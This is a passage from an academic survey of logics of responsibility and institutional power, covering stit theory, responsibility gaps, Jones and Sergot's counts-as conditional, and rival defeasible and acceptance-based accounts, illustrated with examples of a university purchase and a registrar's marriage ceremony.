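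By this test, if the head and the administrator made the result certain, then so did the group consisting of the head, the administrator and a porter who was asleep at the time. This holds in some logics of group action. In others, at the opposite extreme, if a group brings something about, no larger group containing it does. Carmo rejects the general principle that whatever a group brings about, every larger group containing it also brings about, and for assigning blame he is clearly right.

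Conte and Paolucci (2004), who worked in Rome like Castelfranchi, break more sharply with Santos and Carmo. Their *Responsibility for Societies of Agents* defines responsibility by power instead of duty. An agent is responsible for a state of the world when it can prevent that state, and socially responsible when the state is also a harm, meaning that it reduces somebody's power to reach their goals. The agent need not have caused the harm, intended it or known about it. Bystanders who watch a robbery and do nothing are responsible for the victim's injuries, but a small child who causes damage is not responsible for it, because the child has no power to avoid it. Agents cannot give up this responsibility at will, though they can give up the privileges that bring it.

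Conte and Paolucci treat duties as part of what they call task-based responsibility. If Mary promises to send a fax for John, he believes that she has an obligation to send it, expects that she will, and stops worrying about it. Her task normally includes checking the receipt to see that all the pages went through, but not ringing the recipient to ask whether the fax is legible, unless she agreed to that. This is roughly the 1996 notion, plus John's state of mind and the person to whom Mary owes the duty. But a task does not override the responsibility that comes from having the power to prevent harm. If John has agreed to walk the dog and sees suspicious men outside the house where his young sister is alone, he is expected to break his promise. An officer who kills people on orders is responsible for their deaths, and also for having accepted the task.

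The two accounts disagree about someone who has the power to prevent a harm but no duty to do so. Suppose a colleague overhears both orders for the microscope and keeps quiet. Santos and Carmo hold the colleague responsible for nothing, whereas Conte and Paolucci hold the colleague responsible for the waste, to a degree that depends on extenuating circumstances. Conte and Paolucci's view fits how people talk after a disaster, but it also divides responsibility among a great many people, since many people can usually prevent any given harm. They partly accept this, saying that when several agents share a responsibility, each is accountable for only a share of the harm. They connect this with the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when more of them are present. They treat collective responsibility differently. If Mary and Ron both say that they will see to the fax,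 John can hold the pair to it, and the pair decides how to divide the consequences of failure.

### Adding knowledge and intention

Most recent logics of responsibility use stit theory, where "stit" stands for "sees to it that". The theory represents the future as a branching tree and a choice as a set of branches. Roughly, an agent sees to it that A if A holds on every branch that its choice leaves open. Carmo notes that in the original version, no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, which is a drawback for anyone interested in organisations. That version could not describe the head's instruction to the administrator, for example.

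Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for what an agent knows (K), believes and intends (I). They write [x]A for "x has seen to it that A". They distinguish causal, informational and motivational responsibility, each of which can come from a contribution or an omission.

| Responsibility of x for A | By contribution | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [x]A | A ∧ ¬[x]¬A |
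| Informational | Kx[x]A | A ∧ Kx¬[x]¬A |
| Motivational | Ix[x]A | A ∧ Ix¬[x]¬A |

On this analysis, Alice did not see to it that the account was overdrawn when she gambled, because the company might have waited. But the account was overdrawn and she did not see to it that it wasn't, so she is causally responsible by omission. If she knew that she was leaving the account exposed, she is also informationally responsible. Where the agent had a duty, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen grade the blame. It is lowest for an agent who neither knew of nor intended the omission, higher for one who intended it without knowing, higher still for one who knew without intending it, and highest for one who both knew and intended it.

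They also have three senses of "ought". The first depends on which action is actually best, the second on what the agent knows, and the third on the expected value of each action given what the agent believes. If Alice was certain that the company would spend on Wednesday, she ought to have made the transfer on Tuesday given the facts, but not given her beliefs. OEaB cannot express this difference, and much of the argument between Alice and the director would probably be about it.

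The treatment of intention is the weakest part of the model. An intention is a set of situations, and an agent intends everything that holds throughout one of its sets. If Alice intends to wait and knows that waiting leaves the account exposed, then in the logic she also intends the exposure, and her blame rises to the highest grade even though exposing the account was not her aim. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) builds a longer theory from the same components.

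### When nobody could have prevented it

Other work leaves out mental states and, like Conte and Paolucci, bases responsibility on who could have prevented the result, but it defines "could have" exactly. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it, whatever the others did. Where people decide in turn, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts an agent as responsible if, given the earlier decisions, it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the later decisions were. By this test Alice is responsible, since a transfer on Tuesday would have kept the account positive whenever the company spent the money.

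Often no agent meets the test, and the literature calls this a responsibility gap. If a president authorises a missile launch and at least one of the officers then doesn't turn the key, no single agent could have guaranteed the launch, so nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives a simpler case. Two factories, A and B, each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and either load alone is enough to do the damage. If they decide at the same time, nobody is responsible even when only one of them dumps its load. Factory A can say that B might have dumped anyway, which is a bad excuse, especially when B did not.

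Two repairs are available. One is second-order responsibility, which *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) defines for cases where no agent is counterfactually responsible. An agent has it if it had a strategy to guarantee that, should the harm happen, somebody would be counterfactually responsible. The other uses stit, and holds an agent responsible if it saw to the harm when the harm was still avoidable. Applied to the factories, the definitions give these answers:

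| Definition and order of decisions | Only A dumps | Only B dumps | Both dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, at the same time | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Counterfactual, A first | nobody | B | nobody |
| Second-order, A first | A | does not arise | A |
| Seeing to the harm, at the same time | A | B | A and B |
| Seeing to the harm, A first | A | B | A |

If A decides first and dumps, it has second-order responsibility, because it could have refrained, and any harm would then have been B's doing. If the factories decide at the same time, second-order responsibility does not solve the problem, because even if A had refrained, B would still have the excuse that A might have dumped. Testing whether an agent saw to the harm gives the right answer throughout the table, but it does not hold Alice responsible, because she only let the overdraft happen. One can combine this test with the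 counterfactual test and hold an agent responsible if either applies. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* calls the combination bimodal responsibility.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) lets one agent be responsible for another's responsibility. In its example, a prisoner called Beach petitions for release and the governor leaves him in prison. The governor could have freed Beach, so he is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment. The board could have denied the petition before it reached the governor, so it is counterfactually responsible for the governor's responsibility. The paper suggests that this could be useful when the person who acted is not a proper subject of blame, as when a guardian answers for a young child. As in early stit theory, an agent can fail to prevent another agent from being responsible, but cannot see to it that the other is responsible.

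All these tests give a yes or no answer, which is awkward when outcomes depend on chance. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* also discusses best-effort responsibility, which in a probabilistic setting can apply to an agent that did not make harm as unlikely as it could. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility for an outcome among the agents. Its language, PATL-SR, can express what a group can achieve while limiting its share of responsibility, and a computer can check such statements using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper also calculates stable combinations of strategies for agents who care about both their rewards and their share of responsibility. It leaves norms for future work, so its division of responsibility depends on what each agent could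 have changed and takes no account of each agent's duties.

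## Institutional power: when one act counts as another

The head's signature on the order puts the university in debt, but the administrator's would not. The head has what Jones and Sergot call "institutionalised power", the capacity to create an official result by an act that counts, under the institution's rules, as creating it. Lawyers call it legal power or competence, but it exists wherever people organise themselves. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt give the examples of officials who can create a marriage, validate a will, appoint somebody to a post or change a regulation.

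### Power, permission and ability

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt distinguish what an agent can physically do, what it has the institutional power to do, and what it is permitted to do. In one of their examples, the chair closes a meeting by banging the table with a wooden mallet. Anybody who can lift the mallet can bang the table, but this closes the meeting only if that person has the power to close it. They call an act valid if the agent had the power to perform it at that moment. An auctioneer can therefore record that somebody made a bid and still ask whether the bid was valid, that is, whether it changed the price. They find no fixed relation between power and permission. Some societies permit every exercise of a power, while others forbid some exercises without removing the power.

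A signature can therefore be binding even when it is forbidden. Suppose the dean tells heads of department to buy no equipment before August, and one head signs for a microscope in July. If the dean's instruction is only a prohibition, and the financial regulations still give the head the power to sign, the university owes the money and the head must answer for disobeying the dean. Church law contains rules of this form. Canon 789 of the Code of Canons of the Eastern Churches (IntraText version) lists marriages that a priest is not to bless without the local hierarch's permission, including the marriage of a minor whose parents oppose it. Under the canon's opening clause, such marriages can otherwise be valid.

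Someone can also be permitted to sign a document without having the power to bind anyone by signing it. The administrator is allowed to sign the order form to confirm that the prices are right, but the university has promised nothing until the head signs. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes a programming language for norms that they designed to keep power separate from permission, prohibition and obligation.

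An agent can also have the practical ability to perform an act without the institutional power to make it valid. In 1923 Cicely Percival asked a London court to order the restitution of her conjugal rights. According to Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Priest Not Authorised*, the evidence showed that a Roman Catholic priest had conducted her wedding without authority, and the court dismissed her suit and declared the marriage invalid. The priest, Father Grogan, was able to conduct the ceremony, but he knew that he lacked the authority and had told the couple to marry before a registrar as soon as possible. His act was a felony according to the headline, so he seems to have lacked permission too. A person who breaks a prohibition may face punishment, whereas an act done without the required power is void.

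The remaining case is power without ability. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, study it with a broker who has a contractual power to sell an owner's goods, a situation loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. They model the physical side as a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can occur only when tokens are present in the places that lead to it. They record powers and duties separately, so the two layers can disagree:

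- After the broker has sold the goods, there is nothing left to sell, but his power to sell them stands until the owner ends the arrangement or he goes bankrupt.
- If he goes bankrupt after the owner has instructed him to sell but before he has done so, he loses the power. The goods are still in his shop, so he can still sell them.
- If a creditor then seizes the goods, he still has a duty to sell goods that he no longer has.

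The bankrupt broker's sale also shows the limit of this model. In the model, a sale has its listed effects on powers and duties no matter who performs it, and power only determines whether the seller's ability is legitimate. As Marino and colleagues acknowledge, the model does not determine whether an act without power achieves its intended official effect, so it cannot establish whether the buyer owns the Lego. For Jones and Sergot, the main role of power is to determine whether an act achieves that effect.

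Defining power as the ability to change people's legal relations might remove the need for a separate concept. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) tries the formula ◇[a]Xφ, meaning that a has an available choice that makes φ true at the next moment. The paper also objects that ◇ stands for physical possibility, whereas Hohfeld separated the legal power to produce a consequence from the physical power to do the act. Under this definition, a head who broke both wrists would lose the power to buy microscopes, although nobody had changed the regulations.

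### Searle's rules and Ross's word

Jones and Sergot took the form of their analysis from the philosopher John Searle. In 1969 he distinguished regulative rules, which govern behaviour that would exist without them, from constitutive rules, which create new forms of behaviour. People would still drive if there were no speed limit. Without the rules of chess, they could still push a piece of wood across a board, but nothing they did would be a checkmate. Searle gave constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". He called the pieces' coordinates on the board a brute fact and the checkmate an institutional fact.

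The context matters much more in a university than in chess. The head's signature on the form counts as the university's promise under that university's financial regulations, but not under another university's. An institutional fact can also be the X of a further rule, as when the promise counts as creating a debt. Davide Grossi and Jones point out in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, a chapter in the same handbook as Sergot's, that the idea is older than Searle's formula. John Rawls made a similar point about baseball in 1955, and the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf wrote of moral entities that people impose on physical ones.

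The legal philosopher Corrado Roversi agrees with other defenders of constitutive rules that rules make new activities and even new objects possible, but he denies that such rules must have a "counts as" structure. His objection matters little for Jones and Sergot's project. They need the form to fit only the rules that confer power, which it does well, and can leave open whether it fits every rule of every game.

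In 1957 Alf Ross used an invented tribe, the Noît-cif ("fiction" spelled backwards), to explain why a legal system contains such rules. Its members believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a ceremony of purification. An outsider can leave out the middle step and say that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. Ross thought that "tû-tû" has no meaning, and that legal words such as "claim" and "ownership" work in the same way. Together, "if a loan is granted, a claim arises" and "if a claim exists, payment is due on the agreed day" are a roundabout way of linking the loan to the payment.

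An intermediate term such as "owner" can reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose there are five ways to become the owner of a thing (buying it, inheriting it, making it, winning it or receiving it as a gift) and four consequences of ownership: the owner may use the thing, may sell it, may sue whoever takes it, and must pay the tax on it. Linking each fact directly to each consequence takes 5 × 4 = 20 rules. Using "owner" takes 5 + 4 = 9, with five rules from the facts to ownership and four from ownership to the consequences. If the law adds a sixth way to become an owner, the direct method needs four more rules and the other needs one. The saving depends on having enough facts and consequences. With two of each, both methods take four rules, and with a single fact the intermediate term adds a rule.

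Ross concluded that "owner", the middle term, is an empty word. Grossi and Jones use his arithmetic without endorsing that conclusion, and they are right to be cautious. His argument shows that one could rewrite the law of property without the word, but not that ownership is nothing. A theory of power has a particular reason to keep the term. The seller of a bicycle has the power to transfer its ownership. Without the middle term, this would become the power to change who may use the bicycle, who may sell it, who may sue over it and who is taxed on it, and the theory would not explain why these four change together.

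### The conditional

The conditional A ⇒s B means that in institution s, A counts as B. Some summaries trace it to Jones and Sergot's 1993 chapter, but Grossi and Jones date the first paper on its logic to 1996. The idea had appeared informally earlier. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) recounts that Jones and Sergot, in their 1992 library paper, distinguished reasoning about norms from reasoning about definitions, which settles when something "counts as" a thing of a given type. For example, being born in the United Kingdom could make someone count as a British citizen. The 1992 paper has no special connective for this relation.

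Jones and Sergot do not define the conditional in terms of anything simpler. They give principles for reasoning with it:

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution in the consequent | If B and C are logically equivalent, (A ⇒s B) ↔ (A ⇒s C) | Rewording the result makes no difference |
| Substitution in the antecedent | If A and C are logically equivalent, (A ⇒s B) ↔ (C ⇒s B) | Rewording the act makes no difference |
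| Joining consequents | ((A ⇒s B) ∧ (A ⇒s C)) → (A ⇒s (B ∧ C)) | What counts as each of two things counts as both together |
| Joining antecedents | ((A ⇒s B) ∧ (C ⇒s B)) → ((A ∨ C) ⇒s B) | If A counts as B and so does C, then "A or C" counts as B |
| Transitivity | ((A ⇒s B) ∧ (B ⇒s C)) → (A ⇒s C) | If A counts as B, and B as C, then A counts as C |

Jones and Parent (2007), in *A Convention-based Approach to Agent Communication Languages*, restate the system and give it a semantics. They treat what a sentence expresses as the set of possible situations in which it is true. For each institution s, a function takes any such set and returns a collection of sets, which can be pictured as a list of what each state of affairs counts as in s. Equivalent sentences express the same set, so the two substitution rules hold without further conditions. Each of the other principles puts a condition on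 the list. Joining consequents, for example, requires that if the entry for A contains B and C, it also contains their conjunction.

The two joining principles capture Ross's economy by combining the nine rules into two. If F₁ to F₅ are the ways to become an owner, Y is ownership and C₁ to C₄ are its consequences, the two rules are (F₁ ∨ … ∨ F₅) ⇒s Y and Y ⇒s (C₁ ∧ … ∧ C₄). Jones and Sergot justified transitivity by appealing to Alvin Goldman's theory of action, in which one act can generate another by convention. If a raised hand counts as a bid, and a bid counts as an offer to buy, then a raised hand counts as an offer to buy. Transitivity is the only one of these principles that later logicians have seriously disputed.

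The table omits some familiar principles, such as A ⇒s A, which means that everything counts as itself. Jones and Sergot hold that whatever counts as something in s is officially recognised there when it happens. If everything counted as itself, then whenever it rained, it would be official in the university's regulations that it was raining.

The logic also omits weakening of the consequent, the step from A ⇒s B to A ⇒s (B ∨ C). Jones and Parent reject it with an example from signalling. Suppose that in some code a yellow flag counts as indicating that a ship carries explosives. It would be odd to conclude that the flag also indicates that the ship carries either explosives or injured passengers. The omission that matters most for power is strengthening of the antecedent, the step from A ⇒s B to (A ∧ C) ⇒s B.

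### What is official

A counts-as rule does not yet tell us that anybody is married. For this, Jones and Sergot add an operator. DsA means that A is a constraint of institution s or, as it is often more natural to say, that A holds officially in s. Three principles govern the operator:

- **K:** Ds(A → B) → (DsA → DsB). If a conditional and its antecedent are official, so is its consequent.
- **D:** ¬Ds⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. No institution officially holds a contradiction.
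- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem of the logic, so is DsA. Logical truths hold officially everywhere.

Two further principles connect Ds to the conditional. Under the constraint principle, (A ⇒s B) → Ds(A → B), if A counts as B in s, then it is a constraint of s that if A holds, B holds. Under the recognition principle, (A ⇒s B) → (A → DsA), if A counts as something in s and A is the case, then A is officially the case in s.

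Let p stand for "the registrar pronounces a and b married" and m for "a and b are married". If s is the law of the state, the couple's official status follows from the rule and the ceremony:

1. p ⇒s m. (The rule.)
2. p. (The ceremony takes place.)
3. Ds(p → m), from 1 by the constraint principle.
4. p → Dsp, from 1 by the recognition principle.
5. Dsp, from 2 and 4.
6. Ds(p → m) → (Dsp → Dsm), which is an instance of K.
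7. Dsm, from 3, 5 and 6.

The conclusion is Dsm, that the couple are officially married in s. m itself does not follow, because the logic has no axiom DsA → A. Leaving that axiom out is right, because institutions can disagree. If s is the state and t is a church that does not recognise the remarriage of divorced people, Dsm and Dt¬m can both be true, since the logic only rules out one institution holding both m and ¬m.

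The purchase works in the same way, and here the rules also determine who has to pay. Let h be the head and u the university. Let F be "the form is signed", P "the supplier has a promise of payment" and G "the supplier gets its money". The regulations contain EhF ⇒s EuP, by which the head's signing counts as the university's promising, and EuP ⇒s OEuG, by which the university's promise counts as a duty on the university to pay. When the head signs, the same seven steps give DsEuP. The constraint principle applied to the second rule gives Ds(EuP → OEuG), and K then gives DsOEuG. Officially, the university must pay, and the head does not acquire this duty, although the head is the only person who acted. The derivation does not use transitivity, which is needed for the further conclusion that the head's signing itself counts as creating the duty.

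The recognition principle makes official recognition automatic. If the head signs in an empty office and puts the form in a drawer, it is at once official that the head has signed. For debts this seems right, or nearly so. It fits less well where a court has to find out what happened. Van Binsbergen and colleagues treat establishing the facts, which lawyers call qualification, as a separate stage that involves judgement and that people may dispute in court. A logician could allow for this by separating "p happened" from "the court has found that p happened" and letting only the second count as something. But then the derivation would show what the court should conclude from its findings, which is less than Jones and Sergot's principle is meant to establish.

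### Getting the registrar to do it

In their 1996 paper, Jones and Sergot consider an agent x who has the power to marry a and b by performing a ritual R. Another agent y gets x to perform it. In symbols, x's power is ExR ⇒s m, and y's action is EyExR. By the success axiom for action, EyExR implies ExR, so the seven steps give Dsm as before, and the couple are married. But y does not gain the power to marry people by doing this, just as a bride's mother does not gain it by persuading a reluctant registrar to perform the ceremony. Jones and Sergot write, in a passage quoted by Grossi and Jones, "Institutional power is not transferable in that way."

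If the logic allowed the antecedent to be strengthened, it would give y the power after all:

1. ExR ⇒s m. (This is x's power.)
2. (ExR ∧ EyExR) ⇒s m, from 1 by strengthening the antecedent.
3. EyExR → ExR, by the success axiom.
4. So ExR ∧ EyExR is logically equivalent to EyExR.
5. EyExR ⇒s m, from 2 and 4 by substitution in the antecedent.

Line 5 has the same form as line 1, with y's act in place of x's, so anyone who could influence a registrar would be a sort of registrar. Steps 3 to 5 use only principles that Jones and Sergot want to keep, so they have to reject step 2. They also cannot allow an antecedent "A or C" to be split into A and C separately. Since ExR is equivalent to ExR ∨ EyExR, substitution turns line 1 into (ExR ∨ EyExR) ⇒s m, and splitting would again produce line 5.

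The example also shows why Jones and Sergot need a special conditional in addition to Ds. If a power were just a constraint of the form Ds(A → B), the registrar's power would be Ds(ExR → m). But from this, together with necessitation and K, one can derive Ds(EyExR → m), which means that under the state's law, if y gets the registrar to perform the ritual, the couple are married. This is true, but it does not distinguish the registrar, who has the power to marry people, from y, who does not. The 2025 stit paper has the same problem with its second proposal, □G′([a]φ → Xψ), which means that whenever a does φ, now or later, ψ follows at the next moment. An implication of this sort still holds when anything is added to its antecedent, so it cannot make the distinction that Jones and Sergot wanted.

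Jones and Parent's second reason for rejecting the strengthening principle is that counts-as rules have exceptions. For example, a ceremony that the registrar carries out under duress does not create a marriage. If d stands for "the registrar is under duress", (p ∧ d) ⇒s m should not follow from p ⇒s m. But rejecting this inference is not enough to allow for the exception. Suppose that p ⇒s m, p and d are all true. The seven steps use only the first two, and in a logic of this kind an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. So Dsm still follows, and the couple are officially married even though the registrar acted under duress.

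There are two ways to handle the exception for duress. We can write it into the rule, as (p ∧ ¬d) ⇒s m, though somebody then has to think of every exception in advance. Or we can say that p ⇒s m is false in situations of duress, which the semantics permits because an institution's list can differ from one situation to another. But then the conditional expresses only what the ceremony counts as on a given occasion, not a standing rule with exceptions, and we need some other method to work out what it counts as.

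Conflicting rules expose the same weakness. Suppose the head's signature counts as the university being committed, and the finance director's veto counts as its not being committed. If both occur, the university is officially committed and officially not committed, which axiom D excludes. The two rules therefore imply that the signature and the veto never both occur, although in practice they could.

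### Is this a definition of power?

Reidhav and Lindahl (2017), in *Legal Power*, object that Jones and Sergot never define institutional power, and that "counts as" does not single it out. For example, taking a bicycle counts as stealing it only because there is an institution of ownership, yet nobody has a legal power to steal. In Jones and Sergot's notation, if T is "the bicycle has left its owner's possession", ExT ⇒s "a theft has occurred" may well be true of a thief x, and it has the same form as the formula for the registrar.

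The objection is correct as far as it goes, and Artikis and colleagues more or less accept it in advance when they describe power as a special case of one thing's counting as another. For Reidhav and Lindahl, a legal power is distinctive because the agent has to show an intention to achieve the legal effect in order to achieve it. A seller transfers ownership by making it known that she means to, whereas a thief becomes liable whether or not he shows any wish to be. This condition separates the cases well, and it is compatible with the 1996 logic, since showing an intention is an outward act that one can mention in the antecedent of the conditional. But we cannot tell from the formula alone whether it expresses a power, because that depends on what the antecedent describes.

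A list of who can do what, with no definition of power, is no doubt enough for many computer programs. Jones and colleagues discuss a 2010 model of this sort by Oren, Luck and Miles, in which an entry such as "professor(x)" means that any professor can exercise a given power, for example to oblige a student to write a conference paper. They object that the model leaves what it means to be able to exercise the power implicit in the English gloss on the entry. The list does not by itself settle whether a dean who pressures a professor into using the power has exercised it too, which is the sort of question the marriage example was meant to answer.

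Exercising one power can also create another. The vice-chancellor can appoint y as head of department, and y can then commit the university. The notation seems able to express this, because a counts-as conditional is itself a sentence and can stand inside another. Let L be "the vice-chancellor has signed y's letter of appointment". Then L ⇒s (EyF ⇒s EuP) appears to express that the letter counts as giving y the power. When the letter is signed, one can derive Ds(EyF ⇒s EuP), so y's power is official. But nothing follows when y signs an order, because the constraint and recognition principles require the conditional to be true, and this one is only officially true.

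A better approach makes the office an institutional fact, like Ross's middle term. Let N be "y is head of department", and let the regulations contain L ⇒s N and (N ∧ EyF) ⇒s EuP. The letter then gives DsN. But deriving DsEuP also requires DsEyF, and the recognition principle supplies that only if N is true as well as official. The simplest repair is to add a rule by which y's signature by itself counts as something, such as the completion of the order form. The recognition principle then makes the signature official, and K combines it with y's office to give DsEuP, so the university officially owes the debt. Even an ordinary appointment therefore takes three rules, since under the two obvious ones alone the new head's signature does not commit the university.

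## Rival logics of "counts as"

Suppose a registrar pronounces a and b married. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the rule p ⇒s m then gives Dsm, so the couple are officially married even if the registrar acted under duress. The logic also leaves "counts as" undefined. Later logicians have tried to improve on both points, and Grossi and Jones survey most of these attempts in their handbook chapter. The differences are easiest to see by applying each logic to the same wedding.

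### Counting as classifying

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, start from the idea that saying one thing counts as another classifies it. In their models, an institution s picks out a set of possible situations, roughly those in which its rules hold. The formula [s]A is true if A holds in all the situations that s picks out, [−s]A if A holds in all the others, and [U]A if A holds in every situation. The paper distinguishes three readings of "A counts as B in s", and the handbook chapter lists four. In the table, Φ is the conjunction of the institution's rules.

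| Reading | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Classificatory | [s](A → B) | Within s, every case of A is a case of B |
| Proper classificatory | [s](A → B) ∧ ¬[U](A → B) | The same, and this does not hold everywhere |
| Ascriptive | [s](A → B) ∧ ¬[s]Δ_B(A → B) | Within s, every case of A is a case of B, but only because of how s uses the words in B |
| Constitutive | [s]Φ ∧ [−s]¬Φ ∧ ¬[U](A → B), where A → B is one of the rules in Φ | A → B is one of the rules that define s, and does not hold everywhere |

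On the classificatory reading, anything at all counts as any logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". The proper reading excludes these cases by requiring the implication to fail somewhere, perhaps in a country where registrars have no authority to marry people. In the ascriptive reading, Δ_B means roughly "however one applies the words in B". If we hold everything else in a situation fixed and let "married" be true or false at will, p → m no longer holds throughout s, so the law must have given "married" its use there. The constitutive reading requires the rules to mark off s exactly, so that all of them hold inside it and at least one fails in each situation outside. Grossi and Jones's verbal definition of this reading includes the clause ¬[U](A → B), but their printed formula omits it.

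The ascriptive and constitutive readings each imply the proper one, which implies the classificatory one. Neither of the first two implies the other, as a diagram in Grossi and Jones's chapter correctly shows, although earlier in the chapter they list all four in a single order of strength, with the constitutive reading strongest. Suppose the law says that a registrar's pronouncement (p) completes the ceremony and that a completed ceremony makes a marriage (m). Then p → m holds ascriptively but not constitutively, because it is not itself one of the rules. Conversely, suppose the law contains p → m but also forbids registrars so effectively that p is never true within s. Then p → m holds constitutively, because it helps to define s, but not ascriptively, because it would hold there however one applied "married".

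In the wedding example, suppose that p is true and that all the rules in Φ hold. Since p → m is one of them, m follows by propositional logic, so the couple are married, whereas Jones and Sergot get only Dsm. If we do not assume that the rules hold, nothing follows. The conclusion that the couple are married is more natural, but the counts-as statement isn't needed to derive it, because Φ and p are enough. And to know that p → m holds for this couple, we must already know that if the registrar pronounced them married, they are. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the rule itself supplies this step.

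If one of the couple is divorced and the church t does not recognise the marriage, the state's rules give m and the church's give ¬m. The two sets of rules cannot both hold in the same situation, so we have to choose which institution is in force. Jones and Sergot avoid this choice by giving each institution its own operator, Ds and Dt. Grossi and colleagues could use separate words for "married in law" and "married in church", but the vocabulary, rather than the operator, would then identify the institution.

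The classificatory reading also has trouble with power. Like a bare constraint Ds(A → B), it cannot distinguish the registrar from someone, y, who gets him to perform the ritual. Proper classification does not obey the general principle of strengthening the antecedent, but it still fails to exclude y. It adds only the requirement that the implication fail somewhere outside s, and the implication from y's act to the marriage meets that requirement. The constitutive reading does exclude y, because no rule mentions people who influence registrars. However, it depends on the wording of the rules, since a logically equivalent version of a rule need not be on the list.

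*Revisiting Constitutive Rules* (2015) raises a more basic objection. Some constitutive rules resemble definitions, such as the rule that bikes count as vehicles, and classification suits them well. But raising a hand at an auction seems to create a new fact, the bid. The wedding is surely of this type, since a and b were single before the pronouncement, and the classificatory models don't distinguish before from after.

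### When the couple threaten the registrar

Suppose that a and b have threatened to kill the registrar unless he pronounces them married, and that the law treats such a marriage as void. Let d again stand for "the registrar is under duress". If p → m holds throughout s, so does (p ∧ d) → m, so under classification the couple still count as married unless the rule includes an exception for duress.

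Gelati, Rotolo, Sartor and Governatori instead built exceptions into the link itself. According to Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, the four defined A ⇒s B as (A ⇝ DsB) ∧ (DsA ⇝ DsB), where ⇝ can be read as "normally, if … then". The first half deals with brute facts, as when destroying a receipt frees a debtor. The second deals with acts that already have an official meaning, such as a contract.

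Governatori and Rotolo's Ds is narrower than Jones and Sergot's, since it covers only institutional facts. They point out that if somebody has officially made a bid, it should not follow that he has officially made a bid or drunk some water. In Jones and Sergot's logic this does follow, by necessitation and K, although Jones and Sergot reject the corresponding step for the conditional. Jones and Sergot could reply that DsA means only that A holds as far as s is concerned, and whatever follows from the official facts does hold in that sense. This seems a good reply, but then we can't tell from Ds alone which facts the institution has created.

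In *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo developed the idea in defeasible logic, a formalism in which rules can defeat one another. A theory consists of facts, rules and a priority relation among the rules. Leaving aside strict rules, which have no exceptions, one proves a conclusion by satisfying two conditions:

- Some rule for the conclusion applies, which means that one can prove everything in its antecedent.
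- Every rule for the opposite conclusion either demonstrably fails to apply or is weaker than some rule for the conclusion that does apply.

Grossi and Jones adapt this to the registrar. The facts are p and d. Rule r1 is p ⇒ m. Rule r2 is p, d ⇒ ¬m and has priority over r1.

1. r2 applies, because p and d are both facts.
2. The only rule for the opposite conclusion is r1, which also applies.
3. r2 has priority over r1, so ¬m follows, and the couple are not married.
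4. One cannot prove m, because r2 applies against it and no rule for m is stronger.

If we remove d from the facts, r2 fails to apply and m follows from r1. If we keep the threat and remove the priority, neither m nor ¬m follows. So conflicting rules, such as those about the head's signature and the finance director's veto, leave the question open until somebody ranks them, which is an improvement on Jones and Sergot's logic. Defeasible logic also allows "defeaters", rules that can only block a conclusion. If r2 were a defeater, we could conclude neither that the couple are married nor that they are unmarried. That might suit a marriage whose validity a court has yet to decide.

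The same mechanism works in a firm in one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, where a checked invoice normally counts as ready to send, but an overriding rule blocks this when the shipping department has prepared the invoice for a special order. A computer can find everything that follows from such a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, which is rare among logics of this subject. If the rules contain no cycles, contradictory conclusions can arise only when the facts and strict rules already contradict each other. However, somebody must supply the priorities. The computational version also omits Ds and treats the whole theory as one institution, so the state and the church would each need their own theory.

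Governatori and Rotolo say that Jones and Sergot's link is defeasible too. This is true only in the sense that the link lacks strengthening of the antecedent, since no further fact can cancel Dsm. Jones and Sergot could still use the two logics together, with defeasible rules to settle whether p ⇒s m holds on a given occasion and their own logic to derive what follows if it does. Nothing in the 1996 principles seems to prevent this.

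### What the members accept

Jones and Sergot's rules hold whether or not anybody has them in mind. Lorini, Longin and colleagues (2009), in *The logic of acceptance*, wanted to model groups of agents that create and change their own institutions without an outside designer, so they based the rules on what members accept. Let Acc(X, s)A mean that all the agents in group X, acting as members of s, accept that A. Then A counts as B in s if two conditions hold:

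- For every group X, Acc(X, s)(A → B).
- In at least one institution there is some group that does not accept A → B.

For the wedding, this means that everybody, as a citizen, accepts that a pronouncement makes a marriage, while somebody, as a member of another institution, perhaps a church, does not. The couple's status then depends on whether the citizens also accept that the registrar made the pronouncement. If they do, they accept that the couple are married. If the registrar made it in an empty office and nobody knows, p is true but it does not follow that the citizens accept m. By contrast, Jones and Sergot's recognition principle makes the same pronouncement official at once.

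This account comes closer to Castelfranchi's view that rules work through people's minds, and it suits a club or a new group of software agents better than a state. Since X can be a group of one, a single citizen who refuses, as a citizen, to accept the registrar's authority prevents p from counting as m for anyone. Strangely, the second condition would also fail if every church and every other institution came to accept the registrar's pronouncements, which would then no longer count as marriages. Lorini and colleagues adapted this condition from proper classification, where it excludes only implications that hold in every situation, a much stronger requirement than universal agreement.

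### The system as an agent

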